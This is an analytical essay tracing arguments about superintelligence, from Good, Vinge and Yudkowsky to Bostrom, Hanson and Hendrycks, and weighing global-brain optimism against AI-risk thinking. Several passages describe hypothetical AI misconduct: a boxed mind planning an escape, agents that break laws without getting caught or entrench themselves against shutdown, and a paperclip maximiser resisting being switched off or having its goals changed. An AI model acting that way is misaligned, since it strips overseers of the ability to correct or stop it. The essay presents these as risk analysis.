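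A sympathetic summary by HuffPost (2014) matches each attribute to the means of achieving it. Artificial intelligence and online courses would help bring omniscience, connected devices and wearable computers would bring omnipresence, and robots and 3D printers would bring omnipotence. For omnibenevolence, the summary offers education, abundance and closer connections, but calls this attribute "the hardest to justify with mechanisms". It relies instead on a tendency for people to be less violent when they are richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures.

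Even if that trend holds, it is a trend in people, so it would make the whole system kinder only while people make its decisions. But the artificial intelligence and robots on the list could make people dispensable. The better they supply knowledge and goods without human help, the less the system depends on anyone being educated or content. Progress towards omniscience and omnipotence could therefore weaken the main reason for expecting omnibenevolence.

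Heylighen did not think the road was safe. He named four main dangers.

- **Cascading failures.** In a tightly connected world, one breakdown sets off others. His 2007 paper compares this to a row of billiard balls with little friction, in which a poor harvest in one country ends up costing jobs in another.
- **Psychological parasites.** These spread from mind to mind and make people lose touch with reality.
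- **Loss of human abilities.** People who lead a passive and unnatural life may stop being able to do things for themselves.
- **A conservative backlash.** Changes that come too fast may turn people against them.

He proposed precautions, including a "global immune system", and thought they might pre-empt the greatest risks. In 2007 he had already described the police, the courts and the army as society's immune system, and suggested that computer networks could copy the way white blood cells recognise intruders. Such a system might well stop a virus or a fraud, but it would be less useful against a change made through a series of legal and profitable purchases, each of which replaces a few more people.

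Heylighen's four dangers include neither that change nor the superintelligent robots that gloomier writers fear. In the talk abstract *The Global Brain*, he objects that predictions of such robots neglect the promises and limitations of self-organisation. The closest danger on his list is the loss of human abilities, because people who can no longer do much for themselves are easier to replace.

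## How talk of superhuman intelligence divided, 1993 to 2014

The idea of superintelligent robots, which Heylighen left off his list of dangers, comes from an argument published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

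The argument doesn't account for how much harder each redesign is than the one before. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get smarter, the intelligence explosion stops. The argument also applies to a network of people and computers that could redesign itself, and in the early 1990s such a network still seemed a likely place for the explosion to start.

### Vinge's four routes

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of the machine he described. Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence.

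- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He grouped networks and interfaces as "intelligence amplification" and thought this was probably a much easier route than AI alone, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to build. He wanted researchers to enter teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, and to treat a group working over a local network as a "combination organism". He also thought people vastly underestimated the Internet. Heylighen and Goertzel's Global Brain Group took up similar ideas three years later.

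But Vinge admitted that he couldn't show this route was safer, as he had hoped to. He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans had evolved over millions of years to compete to the death. He suggested that a mind engineers built from scratch might be much more benign. Vinge distrusted the network because its parts were people, which was why the global brain theorists trusted it.

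He didn't think AI was safe either. A captive mind that thought a million times faster than its guards would have about 2,700 years to plan an escape for each day they experienced. He argued that building strict rules into the machine wouldn't help for long, since the rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. The same competition meant that governments could not stop the technology even if they all feared it. He listed human extinction among the possible results.

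### Four years to infinity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an American teenager, made the intelligence explosion look like a calculation in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". In the opening, which Goertzel reprints, Yudkowsky starts from the rule of thumb that computing speed doubles every two years and asks what happens when AI systems do the research. At first they work at human speed and take two years to double computing speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months.

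| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time | Speed compared with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 3.875 years | 32 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 1,024 times |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the times form a geometric series that sums to 2 ÷ (1 − ½) = 4 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, and in theory the speed becomes infinite.

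Yudkowsky's result depends heavily on his assumption that each doubling of speed requires the same amount of thinking. If each requires one and a half times as much as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If each requires twice as much, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two years and there is no intelligence explosion.

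Factories also limit how fast computers can improve. If every new generation of chips takes three months to build, however fast its designers think, there can be at most four doublings a year. That rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but it still permits a sixteenfold increase every year, which would be enough to worry about. Proving that a literal singularity is impossible therefore doesn't prove that people would have time to react.

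Two of the forecast dates have passed without the predicted event. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky combined the trend in computing speed with an estimate of the brain's processing power and predicted a singularity in 2021. That December, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked forecasts of this general kind in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that people can extrapolate computing power, but the date also depends on progress in algorithms, which they can't extrapolate.

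At the end of 2026, four years remain in Vinge's range, and his prediction looks much more plausible than it did ten years ago. AI systems now beat experts at many kinds of intellectual work and do part of the research that improves them, though none yet greatly exceeds people at virtually everything. They are computers rather than an awakened network, but they were trained largely on text that people had put online.

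### Why the single machine gained ground

Good's loop runs fastest when the designer can redesign itself, but a network of people can't redesign its most important parts, the people. Suppose people account for a tenth of the time a task takes and computers for the rest. Even infinitely fast computers would make the whole task only ten times faster, because the people's share would take as long as before. Adding people helps with work that can be split up, but it doesn't make any of them think faster.

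In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered the philosopher Max More, who expected human-level AI but doubted that anything drastically superhuman would follow immediately. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with human abilities would also have a machine's advantages. It would be like a chess champion who wonders how to get a queen to some square and has a million moves checked for him in a fraction of a second. It could also have a built-in sense for program code, like the one people have for shapes, and so be much better than its makers at improving itself.

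He thought such a machine could outthink six billion humans, even with all their combined experience. His example was a mind that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out the concept of a letter. That mind is better off than six billion people who know a trillion words between them but have never noticed that words have letters. If intelligence works like this, connecting more people is a poor substitute for one better mind.

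The example shows that a better idea can beat a bigger collection, but not that a machine will be the one to have it. Yudkowsky called the essay "a series of educated guesses". In fairness to More, he conceded that humans all have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mean that every kind of mind hits a bottleneck there. He expected AI to get stuck earlier, when it had to understand its own architecture, and then to quickly pass the human level.

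### Could a network wake up?

Another conceptual objection to the network route was that nobody could say what "waking up" involved. Yudkowsky made the general complaint in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), although the global brain was not his target. Taken literally, he wrote, the usual definition of emergence covers everything bigger than a quark, since all of it arises from interactions among smaller things. Calling a market crash emergent therefore explains almost nothing about it. He accepted saying that one thing "emerges from" another when a specific model follows, as when physicists calculate how chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms. For other uses, he suggested replacing the word with "magic" to see whether anything changes. Someone who learns only that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can make no new predictions about any mind.

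This is a good objection to anyone who expects the Internet to wake up because it is large and complicated, but it works less well against the word "emergence" itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the general notion is that an emergent thing depends on its parts but has some autonomy from them. This excludes some explanations, since a traffic jam is emergent if it happens because everyone is braking a little too late, but not if it happens because a lorry has overturned. In the discussion under *The Reality of Emergence*, a reply on LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that many people believe a soul creates consciousness, and that calling consciousness emergent is a way of disagreeing with them. Another suspected a "motte and bailey", in which people defend a modest definition when challenged and return to a grander claim afterwards.

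The best reply to Yudkowsky is to provide the model he asks for. Bollen and Heylighen's word network passes his test because it ran on exact rules. But it models association, and doesn't show when a network would start to want things or make plans.

*Emergence Spirals*, a much later response to Yudkowsky's post, offers a different test, which is whether very different parts repeatedly produce the same function. If they do, it makes sense to describe the function separately from the parts. For example, eyes have evolved independently more than twenty times, and slime moulds searching for food grow networks much like the Tokyo railway. The test is sensible, but it needs several cases to compare, so it is hard to apply to the Internet, since there is only one.

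### One machine or the whole economy?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an intelligence explosion, if one began, would happen inside one project or spread through the economy. Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book in 2013. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its own tools to make better tools. It claims that it will soon be able to "take over the world" because its costs will fall so far that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing so. Yudkowsky first answered that UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains or human brains.

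Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who planned in the 1960s for his laboratory to use its own inventions to get better at inventing. The laboratory anticipated much of modern computing but did not take over anything. Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that better screens and pointers helped the researchers but did not change the brains that did the inventing. The case supports both men, because it shows how easily others can copy a lead in tools and how slowly self-improvement proceeds when it depends on people.

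Their deeper disagreement was about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought capability came mostly from a large stock of separate innovations, which no one group could produce alone and which everybody has reason to trade. Farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, yet no single farm or factory had taken over the world. He had also argued in 1998 that people make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made engineers more productive for decades, but chip development hadn't accelerated, because the design problems had become harder.

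Yudkowsky thought a few insights about design could matter more than trade. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by a fairly small set of changes, yet humans have built a world industry and chimpanzees have built none. An AI that found similar changes to its own design would have little need for trading partners.

If Hanson is right, superhuman intelligence will arrive as many interdependent systems, somewhat like Heylighen's network, although Hanson did not promise that the result would be benign. In Yudkowsky's view, the goals of one system may determine the outcome, which could be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level.

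Events so far look more like Hanson's picture, since several competing companies have systems of roughly similar ability and methods spread quickly between them. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it seems, because he also expects ordinary growth until the last moment. In a later round of the dispute, he described his main expectation as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Years of ordinary growth therefore can't refute his view, which makes it very hard to check before the catastrophe it predicts.

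### The mailing lists and the institute

Most of these people knew each other from the Internet. Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its mailing list brought together people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Hanson was a regular, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky also took part. Yudkowsky later started his own list, SL4, for people who were no longer shocked by ideas such as the singularity, and Goertzel joined the arguments there.

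They were mostly optimists. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that his first loyalty was to the singularity, not to humanity. He reasoned that superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is good, and more likely to act on it. Teilhard had also expected goodness to increase as mind developed. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to help bring the singularity about, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000.

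Goertzel remembers Yudkowsky in those years as more excited than frightened, and apparently hoping to solve the problem of friendly AI himself before anyone built an unfriendly one. Goertzel says Yudkowsky then grew more impressed by the difficulty of defining "friendly" exactly, and of making a system keep its goals while it rewrote itself beyond human understanding. The institute's second Singularity Summit drew about 600 people to San Francisco. Reason (2007), reporting on the summit, gave the institute's chief goal as making sure that smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. The institute, which began with a plan for reaching the singularity, had become the best-known source of warnings about it.

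Goertzel, a founder of the Global Brain Group, also worked with the institute. In 2008 his company and the Singularity Institute paid for the start of OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's. He held the title of Director of Research at the institute, though by his own account OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After its leadership changed, the institute dropped the project and he became an adviser.

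In October 2010, Goertzel explained where he disagreed in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had found no clear argument for it, so he put one together himself.

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
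2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them may soon turn into something that has no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that humans can't stop it.
4. If that happens to a system without a provably friendly design, the system will probably not respect people's right to exist.

He agreed that the conclusion made sense if the premises were true. He found the claim about random minds plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring "a sense of connectedness with the universe" that would discourage it from crushing others. He thought human values were robust, because they had changed many times and survived. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible, but only after gradual progress that people would notice, and he had no strong opinion about how it would probably turn out. He doubted that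 a safety proof was feasible, since nobody can state "friendliness" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

Goertzel's best point is that a disaster can be possible without being likely. But even a modest probability of extinction is bad enough, and he accepted that AGI was an existential risk. His argument about values is weaker. Values survived many changes, but the people who held them always needed food, company and sleep, and a machine might not.

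He wanted to build simple AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behave, and then decide together what to do next, which might include a pause. AI developers have since done something closer to this than to the institute's search for a proof. But in the same post he writes that "the race is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress". If so, a pause was never really possible, and the plan loses the step that was supposed to make it safe.

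Both sides of the argument saw promise in technology. In January 2012 the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, opened a public exchange with Goertzel by listing beliefs they shared. They agreed that involuntary death is bad and avoidable, that merging with technology can enhance humans, and that humanity is on a risky course (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*).

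### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) counted a network of minds as one of three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance is far beyond anything people manage now. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do at all, much as no number of dogs can do algebra.

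A collective does well on problems that it can divide into parts, such as checking a million photographs, but is not much use for a single chain of reasoning. In the notes' example of looking up a fact online, a person running at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once are only a bit quicker than one. The notes suggest that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well.

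The evidence on how much extra minds add is poor. One commenter under the notes counted significant advances from four published lists and estimated that the number per scientist fell by three or four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed bad organisation, and if he was right, improving the network could help. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries.

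Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. But he didn't think they were equally likely to come first. He gave machines the advantage because their components can work millions of times faster than neurons, and because people can copy and edit software. He thought better networks and organisations might eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence, but would more probably help people solve problems faster, including the problem of building AI. He also took seriously the idea that the Internet might wake up. He found it hard to believe that this would happen by accident, but thought it might happen after many people had spent years improving the web's software and someone added a last missing piece. He noted that this would be a way of reaching superintelligence through AI.

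Bostrom also pointed out that nothing in the definition of collective superintelligence implies that a society with more of it is better off, or even wiser. This bears on the whole global brain tradition. Heylighen had needed separate arguments to conclude that a more intelligent network would also be kinder, and Bostrom did not assume that any of them worked.

### Who influenced whom

Most of the documented influence is within the AI risk tradition. Vinge quoted Good, and Yudkowsky quoted Vinge at the start of his 1996 essay. In his 2015 review, Goertzel found that nearly all the core ideas of Bostrom's book had appeared in Yudkowsky's work earlier or at the same time. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* likewise treats the book as a response to ideas that Bostrom had encountered two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist.

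Vinge's essay has a few links to the older tradition. Its reading list includes Barrow and Tipler's 1986 book, which reworked Teilhard's Omega Point. It also draws on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who stressed cooperation in evolution, and ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has grown beyond our comprehension. So Vinge had read people whom Teilhard influenced, but he doesn't name Teilhard or use his argument.

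The influence of personal contact is easier to trace. Goertzel carried money and arguments between the two groups, although there is little sign that the Singularity Institute adopted any global brain ideas from him. Bill Hibbard's work gave people worried about AI an example of what to avoid. In 2001 he spoke at the first global brain workshop and published a proposal for machines that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices. Yudkowsky attacked the proposal in 2008, arguing that such a machine might fill the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

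Bostrom and the novelist David Brin both knew about Teilhard's idea and explicitly rejected it. In his 2005 history of transhumanism, Bostrom traces a religious-sounding version of the singularity to Teilhard by way of Tipler, and reports that it had not caught on with transhumanists or with scientists generally. He adds that people should think about such large questions without wishful thinking or mysticism. Brin, commenting on Vinge in 1998, disliked the usual picture of one huge being that absorbs everybody and thinks a single thought at a time. He preferred a planetary mind whose members stay separate.

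Other parallels are only resemblances. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay lists events that came at ever-shorter intervals on the way to the singularity, from the first self-copying molecule to the first humans, the printing press and the computer. Teilhard and Turchin had told much the same story, but anyone who has read some popular science could compile such a list. Teilhard had also hoped that thought would perfect its own instrument, which sounds like Good's intelligence explosion, but to reach his idea Good needed only to observe that designing machines takes intelligence.

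Bostrom's charge of wishful thinking fits Teilhard and Tipler better than Heylighen, who had offered mechanisms. To reject Heylighen's hopes, a critic has to show that evolution might not favour what people care about, which Bostrom had tried to do in a separate 2004 paper.

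## Does evolution lead towards what people value?

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) is still the fullest reply from AI risk thinking to the belief that evolution brings progress. Bostrom calls that belief "Panglossian", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists through repeated disasters that all is for the best. A Panglossian sees that evolution has led from single cells to minds, and then to science and longer lives, and concludes that it will keep leading in good directions, whether it works on genes, ideas or machines. Teilhard plainly believed this. Turchin and Heylighen had more doubts, but they relied on much the same history.

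Bostrom accepts that the climb happened. He objects that it may have been luck and that, even if it wasn't, it may not continue.

### A history that every observer would find

If life begins on a million planets, a hopeful hypothesis is that it produces intelligent observers on 90 per cent of them. A gloomy hypothesis is that it dies out before doing so on 99.9 per cent, the figure Bostrom uses in his example.

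| | Hopeful hypothesis | Gloomy hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that produce observers | 900,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an observer finds a history of success at home | 100% | 100% |

Under either hypothesis, observers look back on a run of success, because failures leave no one to look back on them. Both hypotheses predict this finding with certainty, so it can't favour either. Taking the record as proof that life tends to succeed is like judging the safety of Russian roulette by interviewing survivors. Details of the record, such as how long each major step took, might still count as evidence, but Bostrom leaves that question to others.

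Some philosophers would also use the first row of the table. They hold that people should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies, because more observers means more chances to be one of them. This rule, called the self-indication assumption, turns even odds into odds of 900 to 1 for the hopeful hypothesis.

Bostrom had attacked the rule in an earlier book. In his counterexample, physicists have narrowed the options to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find his reasoning absurd. Defenders of the rule answer that giving it up has odd results too. On one rival view, people can infer from their own place in the order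 of births that humanity will probably die out sooner than they had thought.

Even odds of 900 to 1 wouldn't support the Panglossian view, though, because they concern only how often life gets as far as producing observers, not what happens to those observers afterwards.

### More complexity and nobody to enjoy it

To show that the trend could turn bad, Bostrom describes two futures in which evolution continues and complexity keeps rising. Both involve uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software.

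In the first scenario, called "the mindless outsourcers", uploads make many copies of themselves, and engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect it to modules from other minds. An upload that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to make its decisions. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. In the end there may be no complete minds left, only modules trading with each other, and possibly none of them conscious. Bostrom calls the result, in a sense, "an uninhabited society", though it could be very rich and technologically advanced.

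He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons. His objection is that the members of the outsourcers' world have no feelings. This resembles Spencer's point that a society has no feelings of its own and is valuable only for the sake of its members, who do.

The scenario assumes that modules can work well without fitting each other closely. If they can't, the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom grants that this is possible, but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it.

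In the second future, "all work and no fun", the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, friendship, sport and love have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom argues that evolution could remove things it produced, because human tastes already fail to match what it rewards. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. People can live this way because human reproduction is slow, which has also let the economy grow faster than the population and so raised average incomes. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. A single upload that doubled every week would have more copies after 33 weeks than there are people alive today, and no economy could keep up. Average income would then fall towards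 the minimum needed to keep running, and uploads that spent anything on fun would make fewer copies.

Bostrom considers the hope that play might survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail signals health because a sick bird couldn't grow one, and perhaps wit and music signal a healthy mind in the same way. But uploads that copy themselves don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, much as a bank now checks a customer's statements instead of judging wealth by appearance. Some displays are also pure waste, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

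He doesn't claim that either future will happen, and says there is no strong reason to think that evolution leads there by default or that it doesn't. If he is right, confidence in either progress or disaster is unjustified.

### A critic who also wants one world

If evolution did lead away from what people value, Bostrom thinks people could either stop ruthless competitors from appearing or change what makes a competitor successful. He rejects the first option because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure, and because preventing every such change later might require a society that never changes. He would instead tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remain conscious and keep interests of their own.

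One country can't do this alone, because the taxes would slow its growth and rivals without them would overtake it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a single power at the top, could control evolution for long. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or a shared moral code that enforces itself.

So Bostrom, a leading critic of evolutionary optimism, also favors a unified world. He cites Wright's *Nonzero* as a persuasive case that political integration has increased over the long run, and says that the logical end of this trend is a singleton. But Teilhard expected evolution to produce unity naturally, while Bostrom wants unity so that people can change the course of evolution. Heylighen and Campbell had worried that a unified world would have no rival groups, but Bostrom welcomes this because it lets a society spend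 its resources on something other than growth.

Turchin had asked for guarantees that no level of control would permanently become the highest, but Bostrom's remedy works only if one does. His singleton must be able to stop any internal development that would overturn its constitution. He says it could otherwise leave people alone and let them experiment. In his conclusion, he warns that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a permanent, global and oppressive regime. He gives this warning one sentence, but it deserves more, because if the singleton's first rulers choose badly, they will have no outside competitors and nobody inside will be able to remove them.

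### Moloch

The argument doesn't depend on uploads. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes the same process in ordinary life. He takes the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, stands for what is monstrous in modern civilisation.

In the kind of competition Alexander describes, someone gets ahead by giving up something everyone values, and the others must do the same or lose. Once they all have, nobody is ahead, and what they gave up is gone. For example, on a crowded island where rats have barely enough food, one group stops making art and spends the time looking for food, so fewer of its members starve. After some generations no rat makes art, although no rat wanted that result.

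Alexander grants that competition also does a lot of good. A coffee plantation has to sell coffee that customers like and offer wages that workers will accept, so its owner serves both while pursuing a profit. But if the owner finds a pesticide that raises the yield and slowly poisons customers who can't detect it, competition favours using it. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, competition no longer favours decent wages. Alexander thinks we live well now partly because wealth has grown faster than population, and because workers' bodies wear out if employers push them too hard. He expects technology to weaken both protections. He hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition, which would also make it a singleton.

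*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100 per cent. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a small amount of goodwill can change what is profitable. If most customers will spend a few pence more to avoid a cruel supplier, cruelty becomes bad business even for a supplier who cares only about money. Real competition is also less intense than competition on the rats' island, and plenty of firms survive for decades while treating people better than they have to. But customers' goodwill matters only while firms need human customers, so it offers little protection in a world where machines mostly buy from other machines.

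### Selection among machines

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023) applies the argument to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection takes place wherever all three hold, even without genes.

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies and armies will want different AI agents for different jobs.
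2. **Retention.** New versions resemble old ones. Developers copy, adjust and imitate existing systems.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some versions spread more than others. Users adopt the agents that work best and drop the rest.

Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whatever they intend. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off and another has become embedded in the accounts, the payroll and the power supply. Managers who want to cut costs will switch off the first, whether or not either system wants to survive.

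He also reviews the usual explanations for why evolved creatures cooperate and finds that most of them wouldn't lead AI systems to cooperate with people. Animals return favours, but people may have little to offer a far more capable machine. Animals also help relatives, but an AI system's nearest relatives are other AI systems. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't, but a group made up only of machines might beat one that includes humans. He says that greater variety tends to improve a group's decisions, but that adding people to a group of AI systems might not, just as adding toddlers wouldn't improve a jury of adults.

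The three conditions show that selection will happen, but not what it will favour. Dogs meet all three. Breeding made them fond of people because people decided which dogs had puppies. Much therefore depends on who selects, and on how well they can see what they are choosing. Hendrycks expects people to give up that role gradually, as competition pushes firms to let AI systems make decisions and design their successors. If he is wrong about that, the rest of his argument is much weaker.

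Heylighen relies on the same point when he replies that technology evolves by selection for usefulness to its users. A lion evolved to feed itself, whereas kettles are made and sold because they boil water for people. This explains why most machines serve their users rather than themselves, and it is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will acquire an animal's drives simply because they evolve.

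But users can select only for what they notice. Hendrycks lists being useful and appearing useful as separate traits, both of which help a product spread. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be right, and when those people are mistaken, this rewards the system for agreeing with them. What is useful to a user may also be bad for everyone else, as with landmines. And selection for usefulness protects people only as long as they are the users. If an AI system chooses which other AI systems to employ, selection favors those that are useful to the system making the choice.

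AI's history offers some support for both sides. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Its successors learn for themselves and play far better, but they are much harder to understand. People chose the more useful machines, as Heylighen would expect, and gave up the transparency that had made the older ones safer, as Hendrycks would expect.

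### Three ways to choose a future

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a more cautious version of the worry. It defines an evolutionary future as one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future needn't be bad. The main example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers therefore outnumbered their neighbours and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer without anyone deciding they should. Many people today are glad of the result, though their own tastes and habits came from it.

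Three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could agree to restrain themselves, as fishers did in Alanya, Turkey, in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. They enforced the rules themselves. Finally, defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

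If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi leaves readers to estimate the probabilities. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of working gets a ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent, chance that all three fail. To get below 1 per cent while being equally sure of each safeguard, they would have to be nearly 80 per cent sure that each would work, even if the earlier ones had failed. The argument's weak point is its assumption that competition always wins without these safeguards. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably puts them at some disadvantage, and they haven't collapsed. Assadi suggests that they can do this because technology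 now changes too quickly for selection to weed out bad choices, and that this freedom may be temporary.

The calculation helps show how much of Bostrom's conclusion comes from his definition of a singleton. He includes stable alliances, so a worldwide version of Alanya might count as one, and "only a singleton" covers arrangements that few people would call a world government. The defensive route, by contrast, lets separate communities live as they like without any common authority.

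It also avoids the worst danger of a world government. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could last much longer than earlier ones because its rulers would have no freer country to compare themselves with, and could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Hanson worries that a government without competitors might rot, as old firms and software do. Assadi therefore advises great caution about promoting a world government, and thinks agreements between separate powers may be more promising.

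In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what would happen if people solved alignment and machines did all the work. His hardest case is a contest with "locust-like" value systems, which care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose two civilisations start equal, and one doubles in size every year while the other spends a little on art and grows by 95 per cent. The second still has 44 per cent of the total after ten years, but only 7 per cent after a hundred. How much it loses depends on how long the race lasts and whether it can keep what it has afterwards. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about the locust-like systems would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value, but wanted serious precautions in case attack proves easier than defence in space.

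In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) asks how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. There is some reason for hope, because competing animals evolved affection and a sense of fairness, and machines that deal with one another repeatedly might also need trust and good reputations. A reader of the LessWrong version of the talk accepted that machines might develop all this, but saw no reason to think it would extend to humans, or even to machines able to experience it. The reader pointed out that corporations already have reputations and keep agreements, yet "a world of corps only would be a dead one".

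## Would a superintelligence have dangerous goals?

Competition among many machines could destroy what people value even if no machine had a bad goal. The better-known fear about AI requires only one very capable machine whose makers got its goal wrong. Wiener warned of such machines in 1960. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned the warning into a general argument with two theses. Most replies from the global brain tradition dispute one or both.

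### The two theses

In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, which is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence.

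The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

A superintelligence whose only final goal was to make as many paperclips as possible could be dangerous without being hostile to people. It would make fewer paperclips if people switched it off or changed its goal, and their bodies contain matter it could use. A more modest goal might not help. Bostrom points out that an agent with the goal of having just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking that it had 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued.

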